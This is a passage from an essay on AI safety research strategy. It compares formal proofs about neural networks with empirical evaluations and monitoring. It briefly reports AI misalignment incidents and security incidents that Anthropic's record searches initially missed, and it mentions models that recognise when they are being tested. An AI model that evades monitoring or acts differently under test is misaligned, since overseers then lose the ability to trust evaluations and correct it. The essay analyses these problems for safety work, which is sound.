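Pursuing unreachable proofs also takes effort away from other work, which is part of Hatfield-Dodds's case for working on threats directly. The argument is stronger if time is short. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development. If they are right, a method that needs ten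 more years may arrive too late, and the people who worked on it could have been improving this year's safeguards instead.

How much this matters depends on who does the work. A safety researcher at a leading developer can improve monitoring or tests for models that millions of people will soon use, so moving that person to softmax bounds would be a large loss. A university group with a grant to verify neural networks would probably otherwise have written another paper about image classifiers, so little is lost if it switches to language models, and even a failed attempt could show which bounds break first. The lost work is therefore a good argument against a crash programme that draws people away from other safety work, but a weak argument against changing benchmarks within the field.

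The hardest reply for the critics to answer is that empirical methods may protect people better. Nobody discussed here has measured this, but METR's reviews support it. When METR judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, it used no proofs about weights and relied on evaluations of what the model could do and on the lack of public reports that it had automated any key field. Anthropic likewise found its security incidents by searching records, and the immediate remedy was to fix the test environment.

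But the same search also shows that such methods can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It overlooked a set of records that also involved internet access and contained the fourth incident, from January. The company found those records only in August, while gathering material for METR. The later search of 481 million records found nothing else of similar severity, which is reassuring about those records but is weak evidence of what a future model might do.

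Empirical evidence has been most convincing where it shows that models lack dangerous abilities, but developers will lose that evidence as models acquire those abilities. They will then depend more on monitoring and on tests of the models' intentions, in which Jurkovic and colleagues had much less confidence. A proof that held even when a model recognised a test would be very valuable at that point. But a critic would need evidence that verifiers can cover a whole model on a realistic set of prompts before its abilities become dangerous to count on such a proof.
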